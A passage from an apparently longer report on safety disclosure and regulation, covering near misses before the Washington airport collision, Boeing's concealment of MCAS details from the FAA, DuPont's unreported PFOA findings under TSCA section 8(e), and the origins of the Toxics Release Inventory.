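| Radar: within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 | 390 |

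The 15,214 events were not all near misses. Radar cannot show whether a pilot had the other aircraft in sight and was deliberately keeping clear of it, which was normal practice at this airport. The 85 closest radar events are more alarming. (That pilots also filed 85 reports is a coincidence.)

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) was a poor measure of how often these encounters happened, as it received only about one report a year. Making reports mandatory did not solve the problem, since controllers filed about 8 mandatory reports a year while pilots filed about 18 voluntary ones. An air traffic safety specialist, who would speak to investigators only after her retirement was final, described several occasions when required reports were not filed.

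But the few reports that people filed described the danger well. They mentioned helicopters above their altitude limits, controllers handling helicopters and airplanes at the same time, and evasive maneuvers on the approach to runway 33. The NTSB found related problems when it investigated the collision. In April 2024 an airline pilot told ASRS that, while landing on a different runway, they had passed about 300 feet above a helicopter without any warning from the tower. The pilot suggested better separation between airplanes and the helicopters flying along the river. The reports explained how a collision could happen and the radar data showed how often aircraft came close, but nobody combined them before the collision.

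### Why nobody acted

Many of those at risk could not see the data. PSA reviewed its own pilots' reports and used a national data-sharing program, but it had no access to the radar counts of close encounters. The Army did not take part in that program, did not ask for the FAA's data and did not collect flight data from its own helicopters for safety analysis. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off collision warnings in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

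The FAA had access to nearly all the records but did not use them to look for this risk. It used one of its radar systems mainly to study efficiency. Another system automatically flagged 874 potentially risky encounters in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none of the 874 as a near midair collision. The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close". Price (2026) told the NTSB's board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that early counts of close encounters conflicted with later ones.

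Some of the warning signs were easy to miss. Airline pilots filed 16,116 voluntary reports related to the airport in the period shown in the table, and only one in 190 concerned a close call with a helicopter. Airliners there received 13.9 automatic instructions to climb or descend for every 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, so the airport would not have stood out as unusual by that measure. But the equipment does not give those instructions to descending airplanes below 900 feet, and the danger on the approach to runway 33 was below that altitude.

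Even allowing for hindsight, the FAA responded poorly to its own controllers. As with Flight 514, people had told the agency about the hazard years before the crash. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a working group at the tower proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4. Members recalled hearing little from senior management about why the agency had not adopted the idea. The group also proposed marking collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that the term applied to ground movements and was not in the specification for such charts. The NTSB found no evidence that the agency had carried out the yearly chart reviews that its own rules required.

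Another confidential channel would therefore have done little good unless someone had a duty to respond to the reports. The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter, publish a database of such encounters and their locations, and promptly notify the operators involved. A public database would let airlines, the Army and outside researchers look for patterns that the FAA had missed. The main drawback of publishing personal reports is that people may stop filing them for fear of punishment. A database based on radar could avoid this problem because radar data doesn't depend on people's willingness to report.

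The FAA removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025 and has begun using radar data to look for similar conflicts elsewhere. But by September 2026, the NTSB considered 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, according to Ryan (2026) in *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses ‘Unacceptable’*. Two months later, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported on the collision at the request of Congress. The committee found that the FAA had not consistently used the safety information it had to spot new hazards or check whether its fixes worked, according to Ryan (2026) in *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*. The National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* added that some of the risks around the airport remained nearly two years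 after the accident.

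## What Boeing told the regulator about the 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart, killing all 346 people aboard. Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the sea off Indonesia on October 29, 2018. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. Boeing held most of the evidence of danger, whereas the FAA had held most of it in the case of the collision near Washington. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 without seeing all of Boeing's evidence.

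The Lion Air airplane had the same problem the day before it crashed. Its nose kept pitching down until an extra pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know what had saved the flight. This account comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month investigation. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and presentations.

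### How MCAS worked and how it grew

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position under the wings. This made the nose pitch up in one extreme test maneuver, a tight corkscrew turn at high speed. An airliner would not normally fly such a turn, but the FAA could have refused to certify the airplane if Boeing had not fixed the problem. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the aim was to make the new airplane handle like the older ones.

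The airplane had two sensors, one on each side, that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, the software pushed the nose down. After the pilots corrected this, MCAS could reset and push again. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as separate safety issues. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

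At first MCAS could act only in a high-speed turn, at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8 (60% to 80% of the speed of sound). In March 2016 two leaders of the 737 MAX program approved a redesign that gave it more power to move the stabilizer at low speed, because the airplane also had to meet the FAA's requirements for handling near a stall. MCAS could now act from about Mach 0.2, or 150 miles per hour near the ground. That range included nearly all the airplane's flying speeds, including those around takeoff and landing, when pilots have little height to recover.

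Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer and one of the two people who approved the redesign, told the House committee that he had not known at the time that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

### Who knew about the change

Two groups at the FAA had to approve the airplane. One decided whether it was safe to fly, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of older 737s would need. Boeing told the first group that it had expanded MCAS but did not tell the second. Boeing accepted this account as true in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), which put a criminal charge against the company on hold.

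Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep pilot training light. It wanted the FAA to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete in a few hours on a tablet. If the FAA had required training in full flight simulators, a 2011 contract would have obliged Boeing to cut the price of each 737 MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

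In June 2015 Boeing employees told the training group that MCAS could act only in the high-speed turn. The group still believed this in August 2016, when it provisionally approved Level B. That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, whose team supplied the group with information, noticed MCAS acting at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that nobody had told them, and Boeing's engineers had in fact told neither them nor the training group.

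The two men then kept the discovery from the training group. When an FAA employee asked the chief technical pilot about the simulator session, the pilot did not mention the change. A week after the session, he proposed deleting MCAS from the FAA's report on pilot training, arguing that it worked only outside normal flight. He repeated the request in January 2017, and the FAA agreed. Manufacturers must include the information from that report in manuals and training materials. Because the report omitted MCAS, the manuals and training materials for U.S. airlines did not mention it.

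Boeing had already asked the FAA on March 30, 2016, within hours of approving the MCAS redesign, to remove MCAS from another document, the flight crew operations manual. The FAA agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Boeing's chief technical pilot sent the request. The statement of facts indicates that he first learned of the redesign in November, in which case he was not deliberately hiding it in March.

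The FAA's safety group had been told about the software, but that did not mean its staff understood it. The FAA asked a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities to examine the approval. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design and that they had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported.

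### The slow reaction and the broken alert

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and he judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots react to such a problem within four seconds. Boeing included the finding in at least six internal documents on MCAS between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, airlines or pilots about it. Boeing confirmed it had no record of sharing the documents with the FAA, and said it had not been required to. Teal told the committee he had not known about the result either when he approved the redesign.

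The test came more than three years before Boeing made MCAS stronger at low speed. It involved only one pilot in one simulation, so it could not show how often crews would react too slowly, but it gave Boeing a reason to test more pilots before relying on them as the safeguard against a software fault.

The 737 MAX was supposed to have an alert that told pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed. In August 2017, three months after the airplane entered service, Boeing found that the alert worked only on airplanes whose buyers had paid for an optional display, so more than 80% of the fleet lacked a working alert. Boeing publicly blamed its software supplier, but the committee found that Boeing had tested the software in July 2015 and missed the problem.

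Boeing decided to wait until 2020 to fix the alert. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and in August 2018 it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. Boeing told the FAA about the fault only after the Lion Air crash, more than 14 months after finding it. By then it had delivered about 200 airplanes with alerts that did not work.

Section 21.3, the defect-reporting rule that relies on the manufacturer's own judgment, did not cover these two findings. The simulator result concerned how people reacted to a fault, and Boeing did not consider the alert critical to safety. The FAA agreed that its safety rules did not require the alert. But it had approved a design that included the alert, so the alert had to work on every airplane Boeing built. As far as the committee knew, the FAA had taken no action against Boeing over this by September 2020.

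### Company employees acting for the FAA

The FAA does not check every part of a new airplane itself. Under *delegated certification*, it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to check designs against its rules on its behalf. They know the airplane well, and the FAA would need many more engineers to do all their work. But they also work for the company whose design they are judging. (Independent evaluators of AI have a weaker form of this conflict, since developers control their access but do not employ them.)

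In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and more training. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed to the plan, and the House committee found no evidence that this person told the agency. Boeing also did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny.

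At least four others who held the same authority knew of the 10-second reaction and did not report it to the FAA. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, another warned colleagues about faulty sensor readings. They dismissed the concern, and the FAA did not hear of it. Another agreed to postpone repairing the alert. The committee acknowledged that not reporting some of this information broke no FAA rule or guidance.

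Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees suggests why they might have kept quiet. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The international panel also found evidence of such pressure. According to AIN (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plan for certifying it. Delegation is safe only if the regulator knows which parts of a design it should check itself, and the FAA depended on Boeing for that knowledge.

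Sending the FAA more information might not have been enough. The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents did not believe the agency would address safety concerns.

### The FAA's crash estimate

Within days of the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA issued advice to pilots, but neither named MCAS. The FAA had named it in a draft but deleted the reference. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on November 10, after some had asked about it, but did not make the message public. In December, Boeing admitted to the FAA that it had not repeated its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign. The FAA did not consider this a violation of its rules.

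That same month the FAA estimated that leaving MCAS unfixed would lead to up to 15 more fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the lifetime of the fleet. It did not publish the estimate. It let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened about three months later.

Spread evenly over an assumed 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one every two years, so the estimate did not predict another crash within months. The risk in the first months was probably lower, because Boeing had delivered only a small part of the expected fleet. The FAA was also counting on a repair. Still, it repeatedly said that it had not grounded the airplane because it lacked the data to justify doing so, even though its own analysis had found a serious danger.

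Publishing the estimate would have let airlines and foreign regulators decide whether to wait for the new software. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the airplane before the FAA did, so some of them might have acted earlier had they seen the estimate. It was not widely shared inside the FAA either. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the House committee in December 2019 that he was not familiar with the details.

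Boeing continued to defend leaving MCAS out of pilots' training material. In January 2019 it wrote to the FAA that the software did "not affect pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". Even after the second crash, Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate.

### The 2020 reform act

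The committee argued that the hidden simulator result showed the need for a disclosure requirement. Three months later, in December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires makers of large airliners to give safety-critical information to the FAA itself, even when company employees are doing the certification work. They must explain the operation and possible failures of any system that acts on the flight controls without a pilot's command. Manuals must describe these systems and what pilots should do if one malfunctions. Manufacturers must also disclose failures they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic, and later discoveries that would materially change their submissions.

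A manufacturer that knowingly breaks these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The FAA must revoke the airline pilot's license of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters on a manufacturer's behalf. The act also requires the FAA to approve the employees who will act on its behalf, and bars their supervisors from interfering with that work.

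These duties would have covered the expansion of MCAS and probably the simulator result. It is less certain that they would have covered the alert, because Boeing did not consider it critical to safety. The penalty is small compared with the incentive to stay silent, because Boeing would have lost $1 million on each Southwest airplane.

Evidence on the reforms is mixed. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated managers' opportunities to retaliate against employees acting for the FAA. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether manufacturers now disclose more, because most of what they send to the FAA is confidential.

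### How the prosecution ended

In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA's training group. The department agreed to put the charge on hold for three years if Boeing paid about $2.5 billion and strengthened its program for preventing fraud. The total included $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, some of which Boeing had already paid, and $500 million for the families of the crash victims. The fine was $243.6 million, which matched what Boeing estimated it had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain deters a company only if the company is sure it will be caught. The sentencing guidelines would have allowed a fine twice as large.

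The prosecutors blamed two technical pilots. They wrote that the misconduct was not pervasive, that senior management had not facilitated it, and that other employees had told the FAA's safety group about the expansion. The House committee described a "culture of concealment". They disagreed partly about what counts as misconduct. The charge concerned deception of one FAA group, while much of the committee's criticism was of silence that no rule clearly prohibited. The prosecutors' statement of facts does not mention the 10-second reaction or the broken alert. In March 2022 a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud.

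In May 2024 the Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build an effective program to prevent and detect fraud. That finding is the clearest evidence against Boeing's claims of reform. A panel had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight that January, but this was a manufacturing failure, not a failure to disclose. Boeing later agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024, according to the case history in the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

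In May 2025, the Justice Department agreed to a deal that required no guilty plea. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. The department argued that a trial might end with no further punishment. Judge O'Connor dismissed the case that November. He said that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to refuse the dismissal (Insurance Journal, 2026).

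Some of the families appealed and lost. The Fifth Circuit ruled in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that their challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered, because Boeing's breach had ended the agreement, and that the court had no power to review the reasons for the dismissal. The families' lawyer objected in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023. According to McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026), Boeing's lawyer had told the judges that the company deeply regretted the crashes, had taken "extraordinary steps" to improve its internal processes and had paid substantial compensation. In May 2026 the court refused to rehear the case, so the dismissal stood and the company was not tried.

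## DuPont, PFOA and the duty to report chemical risks

Since January 1977, American chemical companies have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately when they learn that a product may pose a substantial risk to health or the environment. They are supposed to report even preliminary evidence of serious harm, whereas Boeing could decide that a broken alert was not critical to safety. Yet almost 20 years passed before EPA received some of DuPont's most worrying findings about the chemical PFOA, and they came from a lawyer who was suing the company.

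PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid, also called C8) helps stabilize the reaction that produces Teflon, the non-stick coating. DuPont began using it in 1951 at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia, near the Ohio border, and bought it from another manufacturer, 3M. PFOA does not break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the air, the Ohio River and landfills, according to Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*

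### What DuPont and 3M knew

*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compared 39 internal industry documents with the published research on PFOA and related chemicals. All 39 came from Robert Bilott, the lawyer who sued DuPont, so they are not a neutral sample of the companies' files.

The earliest document, from 1961, reported that chemicals used in making Teflon enlarged the livers of rats even at low doses. DuPont's chief toxicologist advised handling them "with extreme care". By 1970 the company's laboratory had found PFOA highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed. In 1979 the laboratory reported that two dogs had died after a single dose.

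DuPont also had early signs of health effects in its workers. In 1978 its plant physician found borderline liver test results in 60% of the 31 exposed employees whose records he reviewed. In another comparison, elevated liver enzymes were nearly four times as common among people working near Teflon as among other employees. DuPont had two laboratories re-examine the samples. The laboratories used different normal ranges, and DuPont chose the more permissive one. It then reported internally that there was no conclusive evidence of a health problem.

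In 1981, 3M told DuPont that the fetuses of rats exposed to PFOA had developed eye defects. DuPont began monitoring pregnant employees who had worked with the chemical. Shapira and Zingales count seven babies, two of them with eye or nostril defects, while Gaber and colleagues count eight pregnancies. DuPont also found PFOA in umbilical cord blood, which showed that it could pass from mother to fetus. Two cases in such a small group could not prove that PFOA had caused the defects, but DuPont had written in its monitoring guidelines that a defect rate of 20% would be alarming. The company moved women out of areas where they would be exposed. It told employees that it knew of no evidence of birth defects caused by the chemical at DuPont, and it did not tell EPA what it had found.

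In 1984 DuPont sent employees to collect tap water from their homes and other places nearby, and found PFOA in it. That May the heads of nine business units met the company's scientists and lawyers to discuss whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but reduce the pollution, or carry on as before. The executives understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they chose to carry on, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

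A memo on the meeting recorded a consensus that low, long-term exposure was not a health hazard, but the memo left out important findings. Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that the executives consciously decided to harm anyone, though they found that DuPont repeatedly chose not to fund research that could have reduced the uncertainty.

The companies knew of PFOA's toxicity before public health researchers did, but for some of the evidence the gap was shorter than the 40 years Gaber and colleagues report. A 3M doctor published a study in 1980 showing that related chemicals persisted in workers' blood, and Gaber and colleagues themselves record that published animal studies of liver damage became more common during the 1980s. The findings about pregnant workers and local tap water were much harder for outsiders to discover, because only the companies knew whom to test and what to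 look for.

### How the documents reached the regulator

The Tennants, a farming family, sold land to DuPont in 1984, and the company turned it into a landfill. In the 1990s their cattle began to die after drinking from a creek near the landfill. Local regulators blamed the family's care of the animals. The Tennants had never heard of PFOA when they sued DuPont. The lawsuit forced the company to hand over internal documents.

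On March 6, 2001, Bilott sent EPA copies of records on the pregnant workers and the drinking water, which he had obtained through a private lawsuit. EPA had already used its legal powers under the plant's hazardous waste permit to ask DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA in May 1997. DuPont replied the next month but left out the 1981 results, according to the settlement memo that EPA (2013) posted online.

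EPA took more than three years to act on Bilott's documents. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign organization, asked the agency to investigate in April 2003, and EPA filed its complaint in July 2004. EPA accused DuPont of failing to report the 1981 blood results as the chemicals law required, omitting them from its answer to the 1997 request, and failing to report the contaminated water.

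DuPont replied that the complaint was about "administrative reporting" and "not about the safety of our products", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Says DuPont Withheld Chemical’s Danger*. That September, Bilott sent EPA more blood test results that DuPont had not submitted. Twelve people living near the plant had PFOA levels of 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with a national average of about 5.

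DuPont then gave EPA 41 boxes of documents. EPA had already received most of the material but found three unreported studies of rats that had inhaled related chemicals. These studies and another set of residents' blood tests brought the number of alleged violations to eight.

### What section 8(e) requires

The reporting duty is in section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act. EPA's 1978 policy defines a "substantial risk" as one of considerable concern because of how serious and how likely the effect is. The more serious the effect, the less evidence of exposure a company needs before it must report. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that evidence of cancer or birth defects can be enough alone, because the agency presumes that someone will be exposed. A company that finds a significant increase in tumors in rats should therefore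 report it, even if it considers an older, reassuring study more convincing. It also should not weigh the risk against the product's economic benefits.

The law requires companies to report "immediately". EPA's guidance at first allowed 15 working days and since 2003 has allowed 30 calendar days. DuPont received the twelve residents' blood results by August 5, 2004, and EPA treated its report of them as late from September 5.

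Congress gave EPA no power to write binding rules on what companies must report under this section, so the agency relied on guidance, which companies disputed. Between 1984 and 1990, EPA brought cases against Union Carbide, Monsanto and Halocarbon Products, each over a single unreported study or piece of information. In the settlements, the companies recorded that they disagreed with EPA about whether the law had required a report.

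Section 8(e) applies only when a company "obtains" information. It does not require testing, so DuPont broke no reporting rule by leaving questions about PFOA unstudied. Shapira and Zingales argue that this limit gives the maker of a profitable chemical a reason to avoid further testing, the same effect that Polinsky and Shavell modeled.

The act also let companies keep selling chemicals already in use, including PFOA, without first showing that they were safe. Until 2016, EPA generally could order tests only after showing that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were widely exposed to it, which was hard to do without test results.

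### The 1991 amnesty

By 1991 EPA suspected that companies had many reportable studies in their files. It offered them an amnesty if they searched those files and handed over what they should have reported. A company would pay $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. The ordinary maximum was $25,000 for every day a report was late, so a single study five years late could in theory have cost a company over $45 million.

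Companies submitted more than 10,000 studies. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* puts the number of substantial-risk reports since 1977 at more than 20,000, so this program may account for about half of them. Several companies paid the full $1 million, which means each submitted at least 67 late studies if all of them concerned humans, or at least 167 if none did.

The law had not clearly required some of the submissions. Once a company had reached the limit, it could add doubtful studies at no extra cost, and EPA worried that it would receive too many. Even if half of the studies were unnecessary, companies had held back thousands of necessary ones. During section 8(e)'s first 14 years, EPA had apparently received very incomplete information about what the industry knew.

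DuPont joined the amnesty in July 1991 and settled under it in 1996, but did not submit the 1981 blood results. The program relied on each company to search its own files and have a company official certify the final report. It worked well for studies that companies were willing to disclose for a modest penalty, but outsiders could not tell what companies had left out.

The amnesty also weakened EPA's later case over the drinking water. In June 1991, according to the complaint, DuPont set a guideline of 1 part per billion for PFOA in local drinking water. DuPont said the guideline was provisional until 1992. One sample had contained 3.9 parts per billion. DuPont decided that it did not need to notify EPA because "no health hazards exist based on the information we have".

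That same month EPA suspended its guidance on reporting widespread contamination, and it did not publish a replacement until 2003. In its 1996 agreement with DuPont, EPA promised not to seek penalties over contamination data that predated the new guidance. DuPont argued this promise covered the tap water results. EPA said it did not cover violations between 1991 and 1996. The judge said she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the documents and refused to dismiss the charge, but EPA now faced a real chance of recovering nothing on that charge.

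### The penalty

In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability. EPA called it the largest administrative penalty it had ever obtained. The theoretical maximum penalty for the 1981 blood results alone was $183.8 million. EPA calculated that figure by counting 7,204 days between June 1981 and March 2001 and applying the highest daily rate, which rose from $25,000 to $27,500 in 1997.

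Two legal arguments could have sharply reduced the maximum penalty. EPA's policy applied the full daily rate only when a failure to report had directly disrupted the agency's work on a risk, and otherwise divided the total by 30. DuPont could argue for the lower figure because the 1981 results only confirmed animal data it had already submitted. It could also argue that EPA had waited too long and could collect only for the five years before its complaint. The last row below combines the two reductions.

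| Days counted | Daily rate | Maximum for the 1981 results |
|---|---|---|
| All, June 1981 to March 2001 | Full | $183.8 million |
| All, June 1981 to March 2001 | Divided by 30 | $6.1 million |
| Only those within five years of the complaint | Full | $16.6 million |
| Only those within five years of the complaint | Divided by 30 | $0.55 million |

A judge might even have ruled that the five-year limit barred the charge entirely. Given those odds, the settlement was defensible as a legal bargain, but it was a weak deterrent. Gaber and colleagues report that DuPont disclosed about $1 billion a year in revenue connected with PFOA, roughly 100 times the penalty. According to Chicago Booth, executives estimated in the 1980s that replacing or dropping the chemical would put $100 million to $200 million in annual profits at risk. At that rate, the company would have earned back the penalty in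 19 to 37 days.

EPA reported a significant increase in substantial-risk reports after it filed the complaint against DuPont, so other companies evidently noticed the case. In 2006 it settled with 3M for $1.5 million over reporting violations that 3M had disclosed itself (EPA, *3M Company Settlement*, 2006). That was less than DuPont paid, which may have encouraged other companies to disclose their own violations, although 3M's violations were different from DuPont's.

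DuPont's larger costs came later, from private lawsuits. In 2017 it agreed to pay $670.7 million to settle about 3,500 injury claims. Shapira and Zingales calculate that a $1 billion payment in 2017 was equivalent to about $100 million in 1984, because money invested in 1984 would have grown by then. They conclude that operating without pollution controls could have been the most profitable choice in 1984 if executives thought they had less than a 19% chance of being caught and punished. No document records what chance the executives assumed, but a low estimate would have been reasonable because DuPont had controlled nearly all the evidence.

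### The C8 Science Panel

After the Tennant case, residents whose drinking water contained PFOA brought a class action, which DuPont settled in 2004 for $107 million. The two sides agreed to let independent scientists decide whether PFOA was harming people, and jointly chose three epidemiologists, Tony Fletcher, David Savitz and Kyle Steenland, to form the C8 Science Panel. DuPont paid for the panel's work as part of the settlement but could not keep its findings secret.

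The panel needed far more data than DuPont's small worker studies had produced. Part of the settlement money went to a separate company to survey the community. The company paid residents $150 to answer a health questionnaire and $250 to give blood. *The C8 Health Project* (Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues, 2009) reports that 69,030 people took part in 13 months. Each had lived, worked or gone to school for at least a year where the water contained PFOA. The typical PFOA level in their blood was about 33 parts per billion.

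The project also sent some samples to a second laboratory to check its measurements, which showed that the first laboratory's early results were about 30% too high. The first laboratory then retested about 25,000 samples. Staff used medical records to confirm selected diagnoses that participants had reported.

The panel combined this survey with new studies of its own and other research. It looked for a "probable link", meaning that a connection between PFOA and a disease among the residents was more likely than not. By October 2012 it had found six:

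- high cholesterol
- ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease
- thyroid disease
- testicular cancer
- kidney cancer
- high blood pressure caused by pregnancy

The C8 Science Panel found no probable link between PFOA and birth defects, which DuPont had worried about in 1981. The panel also found no probable link for several other conditions, including lupus, multiple sclerosis and type 1 diabetes, according to its *Probable Link Evaluation of Autoimmune Disease* (2012).

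The findings bound both sides. Residents could not sue over diseases that the panel had not linked to PFOA, according to the West Virginia Record's *Science panel releases final C8 exposure reports, adds new disease to list*. DuPont had agreed not to dispute that PFOA could cause the six diseases that the panel did link to it, but the company could still contest whether PFOA had made a particular person ill. Because neither side could know the results in advance, both had a reason to choose scientists they trusted. The method produced much better evidence than section 8(e) had, but only after a lawsuit, and 61 years after DuPont began using PFOA. DuPont had stopped using it by 2013.

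### Europe's rule of "no data, no market"

The European Union tries to obtain evidence of risk before a chemical is sold. Under its 2006 REACH regulation, a company that makes or imports at least one metric ton of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. The company must submit information on the substance's properties and hazards, with more required for larger quantities. Article 5, titled "No data, no market", forbids sale without registration. Companies had until 2018 at the latest to register chemicals already in use. Unlike section 8(e), REACH therefore requires companies to find out about a substance's hazards.

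Companies have often registered chemicals with poor data. The European agency reported that 211 of the 286 registrations it checked in detail in 2018, or 74%, lacked important safety information. It had selected cases that raised possible concerns, so the share among all registrations was probably lower. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reviewed registrations for chemicals sold in large quantities and judged that about a third failed to meet at least one data requirement.

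The products usually stayed on sale while the agency asked for the missing information, so a company could enter the market with a file that was complete in form but inadequate in content. The agency originally had to check only 5% of registrations in each quantity range for compliance, and the EU raised this to 20% in 2020. Even so, a regulator that finds a gap in a registration can demand the specific information that is missing, whereas reporting under Section 8(e) doesn't show regulators that a test is missing.

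### Confidentiality claims and unpublished reports

Even when a company reports a risk to EPA, the public may not learn which chemical is involved. American law does not generally protect health and safety studies as trade secrets, but companies have often claimed that a chemical's identity is confidential. Under the 1991 amnesty, a company making such a claim also supplied a public copy of the study that used a vaguer name for the chemical. DuPont made the same kind of claim for the three rat studies in its 2005 settlement, so the public could learn that inhaling certain chemicals might be dangerous but not which chemicals they were.

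In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that companies claimed some information was confidential in about 95% of their notices about new chemicals. EPA rarely had the staff to challenge these claims, which did not expire.

Congress tightened the rules on confidentiality claims in June 2016. Under the amended act (reproduced in Environmental Defense Fund, 2016), most claims expire after 10 years unless the company justifies them again. Within 90 days, EPA must review most claims about a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the other claims that need justification. The amendments also let EPA order tests without first showing that a chemical might be dangerous.

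EPA did not reliably publish the reports it received, even after the rules on secrecy improved. In November 2021 the news site The Intercept reported that companies had sent the agency at least 1,240 substantial-risk reports since January 2019, and that only one was publicly available. EPA employees told the site that the reports were also missing from the databases the agency's risk assessors used most. EPA blamed a lack of resources and resumed publication in early 2022. For three years, companies could have met their legal duty to report risks without the public or many of the agency's scientists seeing the reports.

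## Public figures on toxic releases in the United States

Every year, more than 21,000 American factories and other sites report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. EPA publishes the figures in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. The substantial-risk reports that DuPont failed to make go to the regulator rather than the public. The law behind the inventory does not require anyone to release less, so the inventory is a good source of evidence on whether publication alone changes what companies do.

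### From Bhopal to a public database

In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. Many Americans then asked what the chemical plants near their homes might release. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which mainly concerned preparing for accidents. According to *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001), Congress added the yearly public figures on toxic releases at the last minute, and few people noticed. Neither EPA nor most environmental groups took much interest, because publishing information seemed weak compared with pollution limits backed by penalties.

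The inventory mostly covers routine releases, which are generally intentional and lawful, so it provides little information about the kind of danger that prompted the act. A plant could report low figures every year even though a single broken valve could cause a disaster.

At first only manufacturers had to report. A plant had to do so if it had at least 10 full-time employees and either made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year or used more than 10,000 pounds of it in other ways. EPA can change the thresholds, the industries covered and the list of chemicals. The list now contains 799 chemicals and 33 chemical categories, according to ChemRadar's *U.S. Toxics Release Inventory is available* (2026). For each chemical or category it reports, a plant fills in a standard form with the quantities it released into the air, water and land, and the quantities it treated,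 recycled or sent elsewhere.

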